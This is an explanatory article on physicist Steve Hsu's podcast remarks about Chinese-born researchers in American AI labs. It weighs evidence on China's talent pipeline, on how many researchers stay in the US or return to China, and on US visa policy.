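# Steve Hsu on Chinese-born researchers in American AI labs and US immigration policy

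## What Hsu observed and how many Chinese-born researchers the labs employ

Many of the researchers who build advanced AI systems in the United States come from China. Some work at universities, and others work at the frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others), which train the most capable general AI models. The US government treats China as its main rival in AI, and its visa and security rules determine which of these researchers may enter or stay in the country. Whether the United States can keep attracting them therefore depends partly on immigration policy.

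Steve Hsu is a professor of theoretical physics at Michigan State University and its former senior vice president for research and innovation. He has founded several companies, including the AI startup SuperFocus.ai, and hosts the podcast Manifold. In episode 104, *Industrial Maximalism and Its Discontents* (January 2026), he talked to the writer Dan Wang during a tour of Silicon Valley, shortly before leaving for a stay at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Hsu visits the AI labs as a guest. By his own account, he keeps asking the people he meets there, many of whom have Chinese backgrounds, how they feel about staying in the US or going back to China.

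### Who counts as Chinese

Reports on this subject use "Chinese" in at least three senses, for different groups of people. *Chinese-born* means born in China, whatever passport the person now holds. *Chinese-origin*, a term from talent studies, usually means that someone earned a first degree at a university in China. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, for instance, uses the country of a researcher's undergraduate institution as a proxy for country of origin, which can miss people who moved abroad before university. *Of Chinese descent* is the broadest term and covers anyone with Chinese ancestry, including people whose families have lived in America for generations.

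The Chinese share of a roster can vary widely with the definition used. A hypothetical roster might list three people: a researcher born in Beijing who took a first degree at Tsinghua; Dan Wang, who told an interviewer from the Center on Global Energy Policy that he comes from Yunnan, in southwest China, and emigrated to Canada with his parents at seven; and Hsu, an American of Chinese descent who grew up in the Midwest. All three are of Chinese descent, the first two are Chinese-born, and only the first is Chinese-origin, so the Chinese share is 100%, 67% or 33%.

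Conversely, a Malaysian who takes a first degree at Tsinghua is Chinese-origin but not Chinese-born. None of the three categories is a count of Chinese citizens.

### The researchers Hsu met at Google DeepMind

Hsu's own evidence comes mostly from chance encounters. He was visiting Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, to discuss how physicists might use the best current AI systems in their research. His host, who is not Chinese, was showing him the AI staff's part of Google's California campus when they met three or four very young researchers whom Hsu described as "obviously Chinese". The host introduced him as a professor who was helping to make the company's models more useful for physics. The young researchers bowed slightly, which had happened to Hsu in Japan and Korea but never in China. One of them told him, in complete earnest, that if he found any problem with the model, they would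 make it better.

Hsu tells this as a funny story, but the work these people did is relevant to policy. He says they worked on the most demanding kind of model training, specifically pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. All its later training builds on this stage. If he is right about their jobs, their work was central to Google's effort. He also remarked more generally that "you hear a lot of Mandarin actually at all these labs."

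The DeepMind anecdote is weak evidence because it involves only three or four people. Hsu did not say where they were born or had studied, so it is uncertain whether they fit any of the three definitions. He apparently did not get to ask them, though he said he would have loved to pull them aside and find out why they were not at Tsinghua and what their classmates were doing. Elsewhere in the conversation he described the reports he gets from a student in Beijing as "only one data point", a description that also applies to the DeepMind story.

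Hsu's remark about Mandarin is broader, since it concerns all the labs he visits, but it doesn't establish where the speakers were born. People from Taiwan and Singapore speak Mandarin too, as do some Americans of Chinese descent. A visitor also notices a conversation in a foreign language more readily than people working silently, and Hsu, who says he never mastered Chinese, may notice it more than most. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025), a New York Times report, gives his impression some independent support. It describes a standing joke in Meta's AI division, where new hires are told they should know two languages, Mandarin and the company's in-house programming language, Hack. Three people familiar with the teams told the reporters about it. Neither the joke nor Hsu's anecdote measures how many Chinese-born researchers the labs employ.

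### Meta's recruits in 2025

In June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named 11 researchers who were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new AI division he was staffing largely by hiring from rivals. All 11 were immigrants who had been to school or university in other countries, and seven (64%) were born in China, according to a memo that Metz and Tan cite.

This is the best-documented figure on the birthplace of any group inside an American frontier lab, but even here coverage confuses birthplace with descent. The AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin Global's *Chinese Engineers Emerge as Prized Assets in Silicon Valley’s AI Race* (2025) describes the same seven people as "Chinese descendants". The count for these 11 people is seven under either term, but the two counts would differ if the list included Alexandr Wang, who leads the division and was born in New Mexico to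 parents from China. Eight of the 12 would then be of Chinese descent, but only seven would have been born in China.

A larger and much less reliable count followed. On 19 July 2025 a user of the social network X posted a list of 44 people who allegedly worked in the division. The user claimed to have it from an anonymous employee, as NDTV reported. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* sets out the percentages that circulated with it:

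| Share of the 44 | Description | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | First-generation immigrants | 33 |
| 50% | From China | 22 |
| 40% | Formerly at OpenAI | 18 |
| 20% | Formerly at Google DeepMind | 9 |
| 15% | Formerly at Scale AI, Alexandr Wang's previous company | 7 |

It is unclear what "from China" means here, because whoever compiled the list may have gone by birthplace, first degree or surname. Press coverage doesn't clarify this. Sohail, in *Meta’s Superintelligence Team Currently Comprises Of 44 Employees*, describes half the team as "hailing from China" in the headline and "of Chinese origin" in a caption. The post also put each person's pay at between $10 million and $100 million a year, which Meta had not confirmed at the time of Neowin's article.

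The list's figure of about 18 former OpenAI employees is consistent with Fortune (2025), which reported a week later that more than a dozen had joined Meta's AI unit within two months. This is some evidence that the list was not made up, but it is no reason to trust the column on national origin, because a person's last employer is easy to look up and a birthplace often is not.

If the list is accurate, though, and "from China" means Chinese-born, and all 11 of the June recruits are on it, then 15 of the other 33 people are from China, or 45%, compared with 64% of the first group. Both shares would be remarkably high, but the overall share drops from 64% to 50% when the group grows from 11 people to 44, so it is a poor basis for guessing the share in a lab with thousands of employees.

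A more serious problem is that Meta's recruits were not a random sample of researchers at the labs they left. According to eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, seven of the first 11 came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company. Since only four came from elsewhere, at least three of the seven Chinese-born recruits must have worked at OpenAI, at a level where Meta thought them worth an extraordinary offer. But this does not show what fraction of OpenAI's researchers are Chinese-born. An imaginary lab might have 1,000 researchers, 150 of them born in China. A rival that wanted the people behind two or three particular projects could easily hire seven and find that five were Chinese-born, if Chinese-born researchers happened to be concentrated on those projects. Recruits also bring in people they know, including former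 classmates, which would push the share up further.

The Meta figures support a narrower but still important conclusion. When a company with almost unlimited money recruited the people it most wanted, a majority of its first picks were born in China. They were not all junior, though a headcount doesn't show differences in seniority. Shengjia Zhao, who took his first degree at Tsinghua, became the division's chief scientist in July. According to Fortune, he had co-authored the original ChatGPT research paper and been a key researcher on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

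### What Hsu said about the hiring

Hsu discussed Meta's hiring spree while it was under way, in *Omar Shams* (2025), episode 89 of the Manifold podcast. The episode appeared on 3 July, about two weeks before the leaked list. His guest, Omar Shams, had founded an AI coding company that Google acquired, and was by then leading work on software agents there. One chapter covers the value of AI talent and Meta's offers.

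Shams had argued that the labs (he left Google out, since it employs him) are all doing much the same things, and that any secret short enough to write on a napkin will get out anyway. Hsu asked what Zuckerberg then gets for $100 million per researcher. Shams suggested tacit knowledge, the many subtleties that a newcomer would need time to learn. Hsu suggested judgment. Two labs may know the same list of things to try, but one researcher has "exquisite taste" and can tell which to try first, or which stalled experiment deserves more resources. He compared this to hedge funds, which pay traders enormous sums based on past results, though he wondered how well past results predict anything. He also raised the opposite view, that plenty of people know how to do this work and no one needs to pay so much for it. Given how much cash Meta generates, he did not think the bet was foolish.

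The conversation does not cover where the recruits were born. Hsu also posted the episode on his Substack newsletter with show notes, but he did not comment there on the recruits' nationality. Neither the episode nor the post is grounds for attributing to him a claim about the Chinese share of Meta's team. His recorded remarks on Chinese researchers in American labs come from the later conversation with Dan Wang.

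The two episodes are related, however. If Hsu is right about taste, a few people account for much of what a lab achieves, and the percentage of staff born in China is the wrong number to watch. It would matter far more whether a dozen particular people were born in China and could get visas. If many researchers could do the job, the percentage is a fair measure of how far a lab depends on China, and losing any one person matters less. Hsu leaned towards the first view without committing to it.

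### Wider counts

The nearest attempts to count a whole lab's Chinese-born researchers are partial. The Washington Examiner's *This university wants to use AI to boost China's military* cites an analysis of LinkedIn profiles that found "dozens" of graduates and researchers trained at Tsinghua working at OpenAI. That figure covers one university and misses anyone without a public profile. It may also include people who went to Tsinghua only for a later degree and would not count as Chinese-origin under the usual definition. "Dozens" is best read as a low minimum for Chinese-trained staff at OpenAI, since China has many other universities. The Caixin Global digest names four prominent Chinese engineers in key roles at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as of September 2025, but gives no total to compare them with.

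Studies of the whole field, by contrast, cover thousands of people but give little information about any one employer. Those based on conference papers can also undercount researchers at labs that publish little, as MacroPolo acknowledges of its own method. The newest broad study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, from September 2026. Its main result, as reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, is that the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2% between 2022 and 2025, while the share working in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6%. More Chinese researchers were staying at home, a shift that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already suspected from more limited data.

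Those percentages describe where top researchers work, regardless of birthplace or employer, and are compatible with almost any trend inside the labs. America's share of the world's best researchers could shrink while the Chinese-born share of OpenAI's staff rose, if the lab kept its existing staff and hired fewer people born outside China. Measuring the trend inside the labs would require their personnel records, or at least the birthplace of every researcher on staff.

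## Why Chinese universities supply so many AI researchers

Nobody outside the labs can say exactly how many of their researchers came from China. Those who did usually went to a good high school, did extremely well in the gaokao (China's national university entrance examination), and took a first degree at one of a few universities, where they started research. They then left for a doctorate in the United States, which led to a lab job. Hsu explains the supply by "human capital", meaning the number and ability of trained people a country can draw on. China has an enormous pool of students and selects rigorously among them. Hsu also thinks America loses too many of its own most able people to finance.

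### The exams

Hsu recorded episode 113 of Manifold (June 2026) at Tsinghua with three Americans: Gabriel, who was finishing an undergraduate degree in computer science; Justin, a doctoral student in AI; and Alex, a professor of AI and robotics. Gabriel told Hsu that selection begins with the zhongkao, an exam at the end of middle school. He estimated that half of those who take it go to vocational schools rather than academic high schools. Few of these students return to the academic track.

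The gaokao follows three years later, in June. Howlett (2023) told a US congressional commission that the exam is the only realistic way into city life and a white-collar career for many rural families (*Zachary Howlett Testimony*). The economists Ruixue Jia and Hongbin Li, who both took the exam, wrote a book about this system with Claire Cousineau. A synopsis of the book, *The Highest Exam*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes the system as a "centralized, hierarchical tournament".

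Getting into a college of some kind is no longer hard in China. The first two rows below come from Caixin Global's *Fewer Students Are Taking China's College Entrance Exam* (2026), and the next two are Gabriel's estimates. "211" and "985" are two official groups of favoured universities.

| Level reached | Share of gaokao candidates |
|---|---|
| Any college, including associate degrees (2025) | 80% |
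| A bachelor's degree programme (2024) | 37% |
| A university in the 211 group | about 5% |
| One of the thirty-odd universities in the 985 group | 1–2% |
| Tsinghua or Peking University (2025) | 0.06% |

The last row is calculated from exam and enrolment figures. In 2025, 13.35 million people took the college entrance exam, according to Xinhua's *12.9 mln Chinese students to participate in annual college entrance exam* (2026). Tsinghua admitted around 4,000 undergraduates that year (Tsinghua University, 2025), and Peking University's *北京大学2025年基本数据* (2026) lists 4,213 first-year undergraduates. The two universities together had about one place for every 1,600 candidates, and Tsinghua alone had about one for every 3,300. Tsinghua's ratio improved slightly in 2026, to about one in 3,200, because the number of candidates fell to 12.9 million while its intake stayed just over 4,000, according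 to *Tsinghua holds opening convocation to welcome new undergraduates* (Tsinghua University, 2026).

A gaokao candidate's chances are a little worse than this, because some places go to students who don't take the exam. One recent Tsinghua intake included over 300 international students, according to China Daily's *Tsinghua University welcomes over 4,000 new undergraduates*. The odds also depend on where a candidate lives, because admission quotas favour Beijing, Tianjin and Shanghai, as Howlett points out.

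Hsu's own figures are less precise. In episode 113 he put the average Tsinghua student at "one in a thousand" in talent, and in episode 108 (March 2026) he said the university admits about 10,000 of China's smartest high school seniors a year, more than twice the true undergraduate intake. He may have been thinking of all new students, since Tsinghua also took in more than 9,000 graduate students in 2025. The mistake weakens his own argument, because undergraduate admission is about three times as selective as one in a thousand.

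But the ratio of candidates to places measures competition, and it reflects talent only if the exam ranks people correctly. Gabriel's own case gives reason to doubt that it does. He grew up in Hong Kong and got into Tsinghua with an International Baccalaureate diploma, in which he had done well without being the best in the city. He reasoned that if exam rank settled everything, he should have come last in his class. He is in the middle, even though he had to learn to study in Mandarin. He said that all his classmates are brilliant, but some struggle with self-discipline once the exams are over. Justin added that the best researcher among the first-year students in his lab had not been an undergraduate at Tsinghua or Peking University.

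More fundamentally, filtering doesn't explain why China has so many able students. Hsu pointed out that one or a few American students in a thousand get a perfect SAT score, and the test can't rank them any further. A finer exam is a good explanation of why Tsinghua is so impressive to visit, but a country with a blunter one has just as many one-in-3,000 students for its size, spread over more universities. Filtering gathers talented people together and makes them easier for a professor in California to find, but their number depends on the size of the population and how well its schools teach.

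### Research before graduation

Some of the strongest students skip the gaokao. On a visit to Tsinghua, Hsu learned about its special classes of roughly 100 students each. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist who spent most of his career at Harvard, set up one that leads to a doctorate in mathematics or theoretical physics in about eight years. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award for his work in theoretical computer science, set up another, which has shifted towards AI and recruits mostly from the informatics olympiad, a programming competition. According to Hsu, part of the appeal of these classes is that good olympiad results or a specialised test can replace the gaokao, which covers every subject. The competitions may therefore matter more than the gaokao for AI research.

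Hsu thought the students' robotics research was at the frontier, and he posted a video of a tennis-playing robot that one academic group had built with a local company. Some undergraduates he met had already raised money for startups. But he was a guest, and Justin had introduced him to several of these "superstar kids", so he saw Tsinghua at its best.

Gabriel, one of Hsu's guests, said that a Tsinghua undergraduate who wants to try research just texts a professor, whereas a friend at New York University had found such openings very competitive. Justin, another guest, estimated that a doctoral programme expects about three papers at top conferences, and that most students in Tsinghua's Yao class have more than that before they graduate.

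Justin thinks Tsinghua's undergraduates are the best in the world, but only because the system "can filter better students". He does not think the teaching is better. Gabriel's experience fits this view. His courses did not cover the newest methods behind large language models, and he and his friends used AI for all their coursework. On this evidence, Tsinghua's students benefit more from selected classmates and early access to research than from the lectures.

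Hsu heard a different view of the gaokao in episode 86 (May 2025) from Zihan Wang, a doctoral student at Northwestern University and former intern at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Wang said that gaokao mathematics needs only a little basic knowledge, which students learn to combine layer upon layer until they can solve very hard problems. He thought he had learned a lot from it, which would mean the exam trains students as well as sorting them. Hsu replied that he had never heard anyone praise this side of the exam before.

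Researchers could test how much attending Tsinghua adds by comparing applicants who just made the cut-off score with applicants who just missed it, since the two groups would be almost equally able at 18. If those who got in later published much more, the university or its name would explain the gap. If they did not, the success of Tsinghua's graduates would be mostly due to the university selecting able students.

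### Zihan Wang's route to America

Wang's career shows that the supply extends well beyond Tsinghua. He went to school in Wuhan and then to Renmin University in Beijing, which Hsu knew mainly for the humanities and social sciences. Its school of AI was about five years old, and Wang attributed its rise to heavy investment. He worked on DeepSeek-V2 as an intern, graduated in 2024 and left for Northwestern. Several of his high school classmates also went to American universities, including Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

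Wang described his decision as a choice of adviser rather than of country. His adviser worked on robotics and on models that handle both images and text, and he said that with his background he would have found it hard to get into robotics in China. A lab mate chose Tsinghua for the same kind of reason, because it was stronger in information retrieval. Wang thought students with strong publication records split about "half and half" between the two countries, though he said he wasn't confident enough to offer that as a statistic. Justin gave a similar estimate for the Yao class, with 50 to 60% going to the United States.

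A large part of the pool still goes abroad, as much because of particular professors as because of countries. Justin said that Chinese society still sees the ideal path as a first degree at Tsinghua, then a doctorate at MIT, Stanford or Berkeley, and preferably a life in America after that.

### Where the ablest Americans go

The other half of Hsu's argument is about how each country uses its talent. In episode 84 (April 2025), he recalled that most theoretical physicists of his generation had to leave the field, even those with doctorates from top programmes. Most went into quantitative finance, where they priced derivatives or designed trading algorithms. Silicon Valley was the second most common destination. During the Cold War, he said, such people would have gone into defence research. He thought the United States would probably be better off if fewer of them went into finance, though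 he was wary of interfering with the market that sets their pay. One remedy he discussed was ending the tax break that lets hedge fund partners pay a lower rate than ordinary employees.

China has intervened much more directly. Hsu recalled a cap of around $600,000 a year on fund managers' pay. His host asked whether DeepSeek, which grew out of a trading fund, had vindicated that policy. Hsu thought this went "a little bit too far", because DeepSeek's founder was unusually idealistic, had great technical ability, and might have done the same thing whatever the government's attitude to trading.

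Hsu was talking about the national interest here, but his point could also help explain who staffs the labs. If able Americans go to hedge funds, the labs have fewer of them to hire, and the Chinese share of their staff goes up. This is plausible, but the contrast between the two countries is weaker than it looks. Justin said that Yao class students who skipped a doctorate also used to go into quantitative trading, and only recently have some gone to DeepSeek or ByteDance instead. Hsu's American evidence comes mostly from physicists who finished their doctorates decades ago. The labs now compete with hedge funds on pay, as Meta's offers showed, so finance should be taking fewer potential AI researchers than it once did.

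### Other explanations for a high Chinese share

A high Chinese share in American labs is weak evidence for Hsu's argument, because different causes can produce the same number. Suppose that China produces 1,000 outstanding AI graduates a year and America 500, and that half of the Chinese graduates emigrate. The labs then choose from 500 Chinese and 500 American candidates, so half the candidates are Chinese. If China produced only 500 outstanding graduates and all of them emigrated, the share would be the same. If 200 of the Americans in the first example went into finance, the Chinese share would rise to 63% without any change in China's universities.

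Emigration would be the easiest of these causes to check. Someone could follow every member of a few Yao classes and compare the undergraduate publications of those who left and those who stayed. The students who left may be the strongest, or they may just mind the distance least. Justin knew top students who wouldn't apply to American universities because they wanted to be near home.

American doctoral programmes could also help explain why the labs hire so many Chinese researchers. Justin said that most doctoral students in the US are Chinese, but he gave no data, and his experience was limited to mathematics, statistics and computer science departments. Chinese students might be numerous there without being more able than others. Justin said that a doctorate carries so much prestige in China that top students pursue one for that alone, while Hsu suspected that many of MIT's best computer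 science graduates now go straight to a company. A lab that recruits from doctoral programmes would then hire many Chinese researchers because many of the candidates are Chinese. If this is the explanation, the Chinese share of a lab's new hires should match the Chinese share of recent doctorates in the departments it recruits from.

Personal networks are harder to measure, but they come up throughout these interviews. Alex got his post at Tsinghua with the help of a former co-worker, and later referred one of Justin's younger friends to a professor, who made the friend an offer. Wang uses mostly Chinese-built software tools because his friends use them and can answer his questions. Labs could find out how much networks matter by checking their hiring records to see whether referred candidates get more offers than unreferred ones with equally good publications. Although networks can help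 an existing group grow, they can't explain how its first members were hired.

The best evidence for Hsu's view is MacroPolo's finding that the Chinese-origin share of top AI researchers worldwide rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. If a lab hired from this group without regard to origin, nearly half its staff would be of Chinese origin, which makes the 50% on Meta's leaked list much less surprising. However, American labs do not hire evenly from the whole world, and they mostly cannot hire people who stay in China.

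Those figures support the idea of a large pool of students better than that of a superior filter. The gaokao was fiercely selective long before 2019, and China's population grew far too little between 2019 and 2022 to explain the increase. The most likely causes are that more students chose AI and more money was invested in training them, although a surge in Chinese submissions to the conferences that MacroPolo sampled would have had the same effect. Renmin's school of AI is an example of this investment, but it opened too late for its graduates to account for the 2022 figure.

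The Carnegie Endowment's newer figure, 40.6% working in China in 2025, is based on where researchers work, not where they earned their first degree, so it does not continue MacroPolo's series. But it means that American labs can no longer count on getting more researchers as the Chinese pool grows.

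## Whether Chinese researchers stay in America or go home

How much of China's growing pool of graduates reaches American labs depends on how many leave China and how many later return. Hsu and Dan Wang discussed this in their January 2026 conversation, and neither claimed to know the answer.

### The exchange between Hsu and Wang

Hsu raised a theme of Wang's book, that even successful people in China feel insecure. A business may depend on a patron high in the Communist Party who can lose power in a corruption case. Hsu suggested that this is why such families send their children to Western universities and buy property in Vancouver. Wang agreed, citing the party's disciplining of around a million officials in the previous year, the pay cap of about $300,000 at big state banks, and Xi Jinping's own daughter having studied at Harvard. Wang said that people who can get an American degree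 or passport generally take it, and that Americans very rarely feel a need to do the reverse.

Hsu replied that Chinese-born people working in the United States would all recognise this picture, but he wasn't sure how many of them felt that way. He knew many people who thought now was the time to go back, because Chinese companies were doing cutting-edge work and a researcher would give up nothing intellectually by choosing Tsinghua over Harvard. He said he did not know whether China would really lose 50% of its top people, and called this a key variable for the country's future. If it lost only 10%, he thought, it would have a potentially "overwhelming" advantage in human capital over the United States.

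Wang answered that, as he remembered it, 90% of the major AI researchers who had published in big papers over the last couple of years were still in the US. This was more relevant than his earlier examples about officials, bankers and internet companies. The party can take away an official's position or a tycoon's business, but a young researcher who trains models has much less to lose.

### What happened to 100 researchers

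Wang's figure almost certainly comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), by Sheehan and Zhuang, although he misremembered whom they had followed. They started with 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. Exactly 100 of them had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 were at Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

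Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, more than half of them at large ones such as Google, Meta and Nvidia. Another 40 were professors, and six were postdocs or still finishing doctorates.

Thirteen departures in six years is a little over 2% a year, which is low for a period that included pandemic travel bans and a sharp decline in relations between the two countries. The 87% who stayed is also close to the historical figure of around 90% for the long-term stay rate of Chinese researchers who came for American doctorates. But with a sample of only 100 people, allowing for chance alone, the true stay rate for similar researchers could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

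A bigger limitation is that everyone in the sample was already in America in 2019. It leaves out people who finished a doctorate and went home before then, and people who arrived later, like Zihan Wang. The study is good evidence about established researchers but can't show what today's students will do.

The headcount may also understate what America lost. Of the ten who went to China, two founded startups, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, had gone from Tsinghua to Carnegie Mellon for his doctorate. He returned in 2023 to start Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars and develops the Kimi models. If Hsu is right that a few people with exceptional taste account for much of a lab's success, Yang's departure could matter more than several others combined.

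### Retention and attraction

Wang's 90% and Hsu's 10% are percentages of different groups, so both can be true. Wang's figure measures *retention*, the share of researchers already abroad who remain there after a given time. Hsu was asking what share of all its top people China loses. That share is retention multiplied by *attraction*, the share of a country's top graduates who go abroad.

Suppose that China produces 1,000 outstanding AI graduates in a year and that all those who leave go to America:

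| | Few leave | Many leave |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Go to America | 111 | 556 |
| Remain in America | 100 | 500 |
| Return to China | 11 | 56 |
| America's retention | 90% | 90% |
| China's loss | 10% | 50% |

In both columns, 90% of the arrivals stay in America, so Wang's statistic fits either of Hsu's scenarios. Better retention would barely help America in the first column, because China would lose only 11% of its graduates even if all 111 emigrants stayed for good.

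### How many China loses

The best estimate of China's actual loss comes from a 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Ma and Yang. Among NeurIPS 2025 authors with a first degree from China, 69% worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. Ma and Yang call this China's retention rate, but it includes researchers who never went abroad. The loss that Hsu asked about is the share working outside China, which fell from 63% in the 2019 sample that Sheehan and Zhuang used to 43% in 2022 and 31% in 2025. The loss is between Hsu's two scenarios and has been moving towards the lower one.

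Some rough arithmetic supports Hsu's view that this variable is decisive. Chinese-origin researchers made up 57% of the 2025 sample. The estimates here assume that any change in the number leaving China would have changed the American total by the same amount. If 10% had left, China would have had about 53% of these elite researchers and the United States 22%. If 50% had left, the United States would have led by about 45% to 30%. The two countries would have been level if about 37% had left, a share between the actual figures for 2022 and 2025.

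Few of the researchers behind this shift seem to have left America. Chinese-origin researchers working outside China made up about 20% of the whole sample in 2022 and 18% in 2025, while those working in China rose from 26% to 39%. One would expect this pattern if most of those already abroad stayed there and fewer new researchers left China. The Carnegie Endowment study also found that the Chinese-origin share of researchers working in the United States rose by four percentage points, even as America's overall share of researchers fell.

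The same study reports 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio does not show how many Chinese researchers stay in America for each one who goes home. Origin means the country of the first degree, so a Tsinghua graduate who moves back from California to Beijing leaves the first group without joining the second. Someone born in Beijing who earns a first degree at Berkeley and then goes home counts as a US-origin researcher in China.

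China's reported net loss of 1,729 researchers in 2025 appears to be the difference between the number who took first degrees in China and the number who work there. Those groups make up 57% and 41% of a sample of just over 10,000, which gives roughly that figure. If so, the figure covers moves made over whole careers, and most of those people left China years before 2025.

Changes in method may explain part of the swing towards China. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the career histories come from OpenReview, the conference's submissions website, where researchers enter their own details. Ma and Yang used more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors, whereas the 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample. If researchers in China fill in their profiles more often than those elsewhere, the new figures for China's share are too high.

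Like MacroPolo's counts, the new study under-represents labs that publish little. Google employed more of the sampled authors than any other institution in 2022, but Peking University employed the most in 2025. Google may have lost researchers, or its researchers may have published less.

City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a separate count, which it attributes to The Economist, in which half of the researchers presenting at the same 2025 conference had begun their careers in China. That is lower than 57%, but far above the 2019 level.

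### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek shows how much a Chinese company can do with researchers who never left China. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to trace the careers of everyone named on its main technical papers. Their first edition, described in Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025), covered 223 authors. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 authors across seven papers. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them had returned to China.

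This finding is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's because the two studies selected people differently. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in America and checked where they went. Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, which excluded most of those who had settled at American institutions and made a high proportion of returnees almost certain.

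Many of the DeepSeek authors who had been in America had also stayed only briefly. Johnston and Zegart reported in the first edition of *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that 24% of the DeepSeek authors had ties to the United States, and that 63% of these had spent just one year there. Visitors who go home on schedule after a year hardly count as immigrants America failed to keep.

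The study is more useful as evidence on attraction, because it shows that a leading lab can recruit more than half of its researchers from people with no recorded experience abroad. Foreign experience may still be valuable among the lab's core researchers. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had careers entirely in China, although some of the other 21 may lack recorded affiliations. The 80 authors with any American affiliation were also the most cited group, according to the Hoover Institution update.

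### Why some researchers go back

Wang twice asked Hsu how many of the Chinese researchers he was meeting in Silicon Valley wanted to move to China. Both times, Hsu described someone in Beijing instead of giving a number. One was a bilingual Chinese American from California who had chosen Tsinghua for his doctorate in AI. He told Hsu that research is livelier in Beijing than at Stanford, because Chinese academics work closely with ByteDance and other companies that build frontier models. Most people at Stanford can't take part in such work, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do among themselves.

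The other was Hsu's host for his upcoming visit, a new assistant professor at Tsinghua who had been a postdoc at a top American university. Hsu guessed that his host cared about how many smart students he could get, how much research money he had and which companies he could work with, and probably never thought about getting into trouble with the party.

Hsu thought food might decide whether some people stay. He mentioned a billionaire investor in Beijing, formerly a prominent technologist at a big American company, who says he can't have the same quality of life in the United States. In Beijing he orders on his phone, and something delicious arrives at his office 20 minutes later. Wang attributed this to cheap labour.

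Most of these reasons apply better to academics than to the staff of frontier labs. A doctoral student at Stanford who can't get near a frontier model has good reason to envy researchers in Beijing, but a pre-training researcher at Google DeepMind already has that access. The Californian student grew up in America, so he is not a returnee. Justin, the doctoral student Hsu interviewed at Tsinghua, was less impressed by Beijing and thought that most frontier research was still in the United States, although China was catching up very quickly.

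Some researchers do leave the labs. The business news site KrASIA reported that Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, moved to the Chinese technology company Tencent. Chinese companies including Ant Group and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS to recruit returnees. Sheehan told the site that five or ten years earlier, anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but by 2025 China offered many such opportunities.

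A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 70% of the AI researchers around them stay in America and 30% return to China. That is about three times the return rate Sheehan and Zhuang found. It is one student's impression, but the difference is plausible because people looking for a first job can move more easily than people who were already established in 2019. *The returnees* (Liu 2026) also describes a growing number of AI researchers going back. If the student's circle is typical, fewer recent graduates may be staying, and studies of older researchers would not yet show it.

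Damien Ma attributes the shift towards China to both a push and a pull. The pull is China's AI industry, which he called "formidable", with companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot (The News International, *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026). Visa rules and fear of investigation are part of the push.

### Political freedom and research

Hsu doubts that researchers need political freedom to do their best work. If they do need it, America has an advantage that Chinese salaries cannot match. But he said that the kind of genius who will improve a language model may not think about politics at all. Such a person wants to sit in an office and work, and could do that "just as well in Beijing as in Mountain View".

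Both men drew on Soviet history. Wang cited the Harvard historian Loren Graham, who judged the collapse of the Soviet Union worse for science than Stalin's purges, because the money stopped. Some scientists had done prize-winning work soon after leaving the labour camps. Wang concluded that money is good for science, and noted that China was spending heavily while the Trump administration was cutting some research funding.

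Hsu finished his doctorate in 1991 and competed for jobs with scientists arriving from the former Soviet Union. He recalled that they missed a system that had provided food, salaries and even closed cities where they could concentrate on research. Under that system, they knew to avoid certain subjects, such as a bad wheat harvest in Ukraine, but were free to study electrons.

Wang replied that Hsu's genius would do even better in a country where he could also criticise the harvest. He thought science can succeed under authoritarian rule but freer societies can still do it better, and he pointed out that American science was ultimately superior to Soviet science in most ways. This is weak evidence, because the United States was also much richer than the Soviet Union, and Wang had just argued that money matters. A fairer test would compare free and unfree countries that spent similar amounts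 on science.

The Soviet example is even weaker evidence of where researchers would choose to live. Scientists under Stalin could not freely emigrate, so their staying and working does not show that they were content. Chinese researchers can often choose where to live, and some may prefer America for its freedoms even if they would write the same papers in Beijing. Others may prefer it for its advanced chips. Training large models takes enormous numbers of them, and Sheehan and Zhuang count access to them as a major American advantage. Even a pre-training researcher with no interest in politics could therefore get more done in America than in China.

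## How visa rules and security suspicion affect Chinese researchers

America's chips attract researchers only if they can enter the country and feel safe enough to stay. Hsu has said little about the rules for entering and staying. His clearest remark came in episode 94 of Manifold (September 2025), a conversation with Kyle Chan, a Princeton sociologist who studies Chinese industrial policy. Hsu said he was very worried "because right now we're doing everything wrong". For example, he said, the United States was making it harder for foreign students to come and cutting funding to large parts of science. He allowed that this might be a "transient hiccup" of a few years, but he thought it could do lasting damage to American competitiveness.

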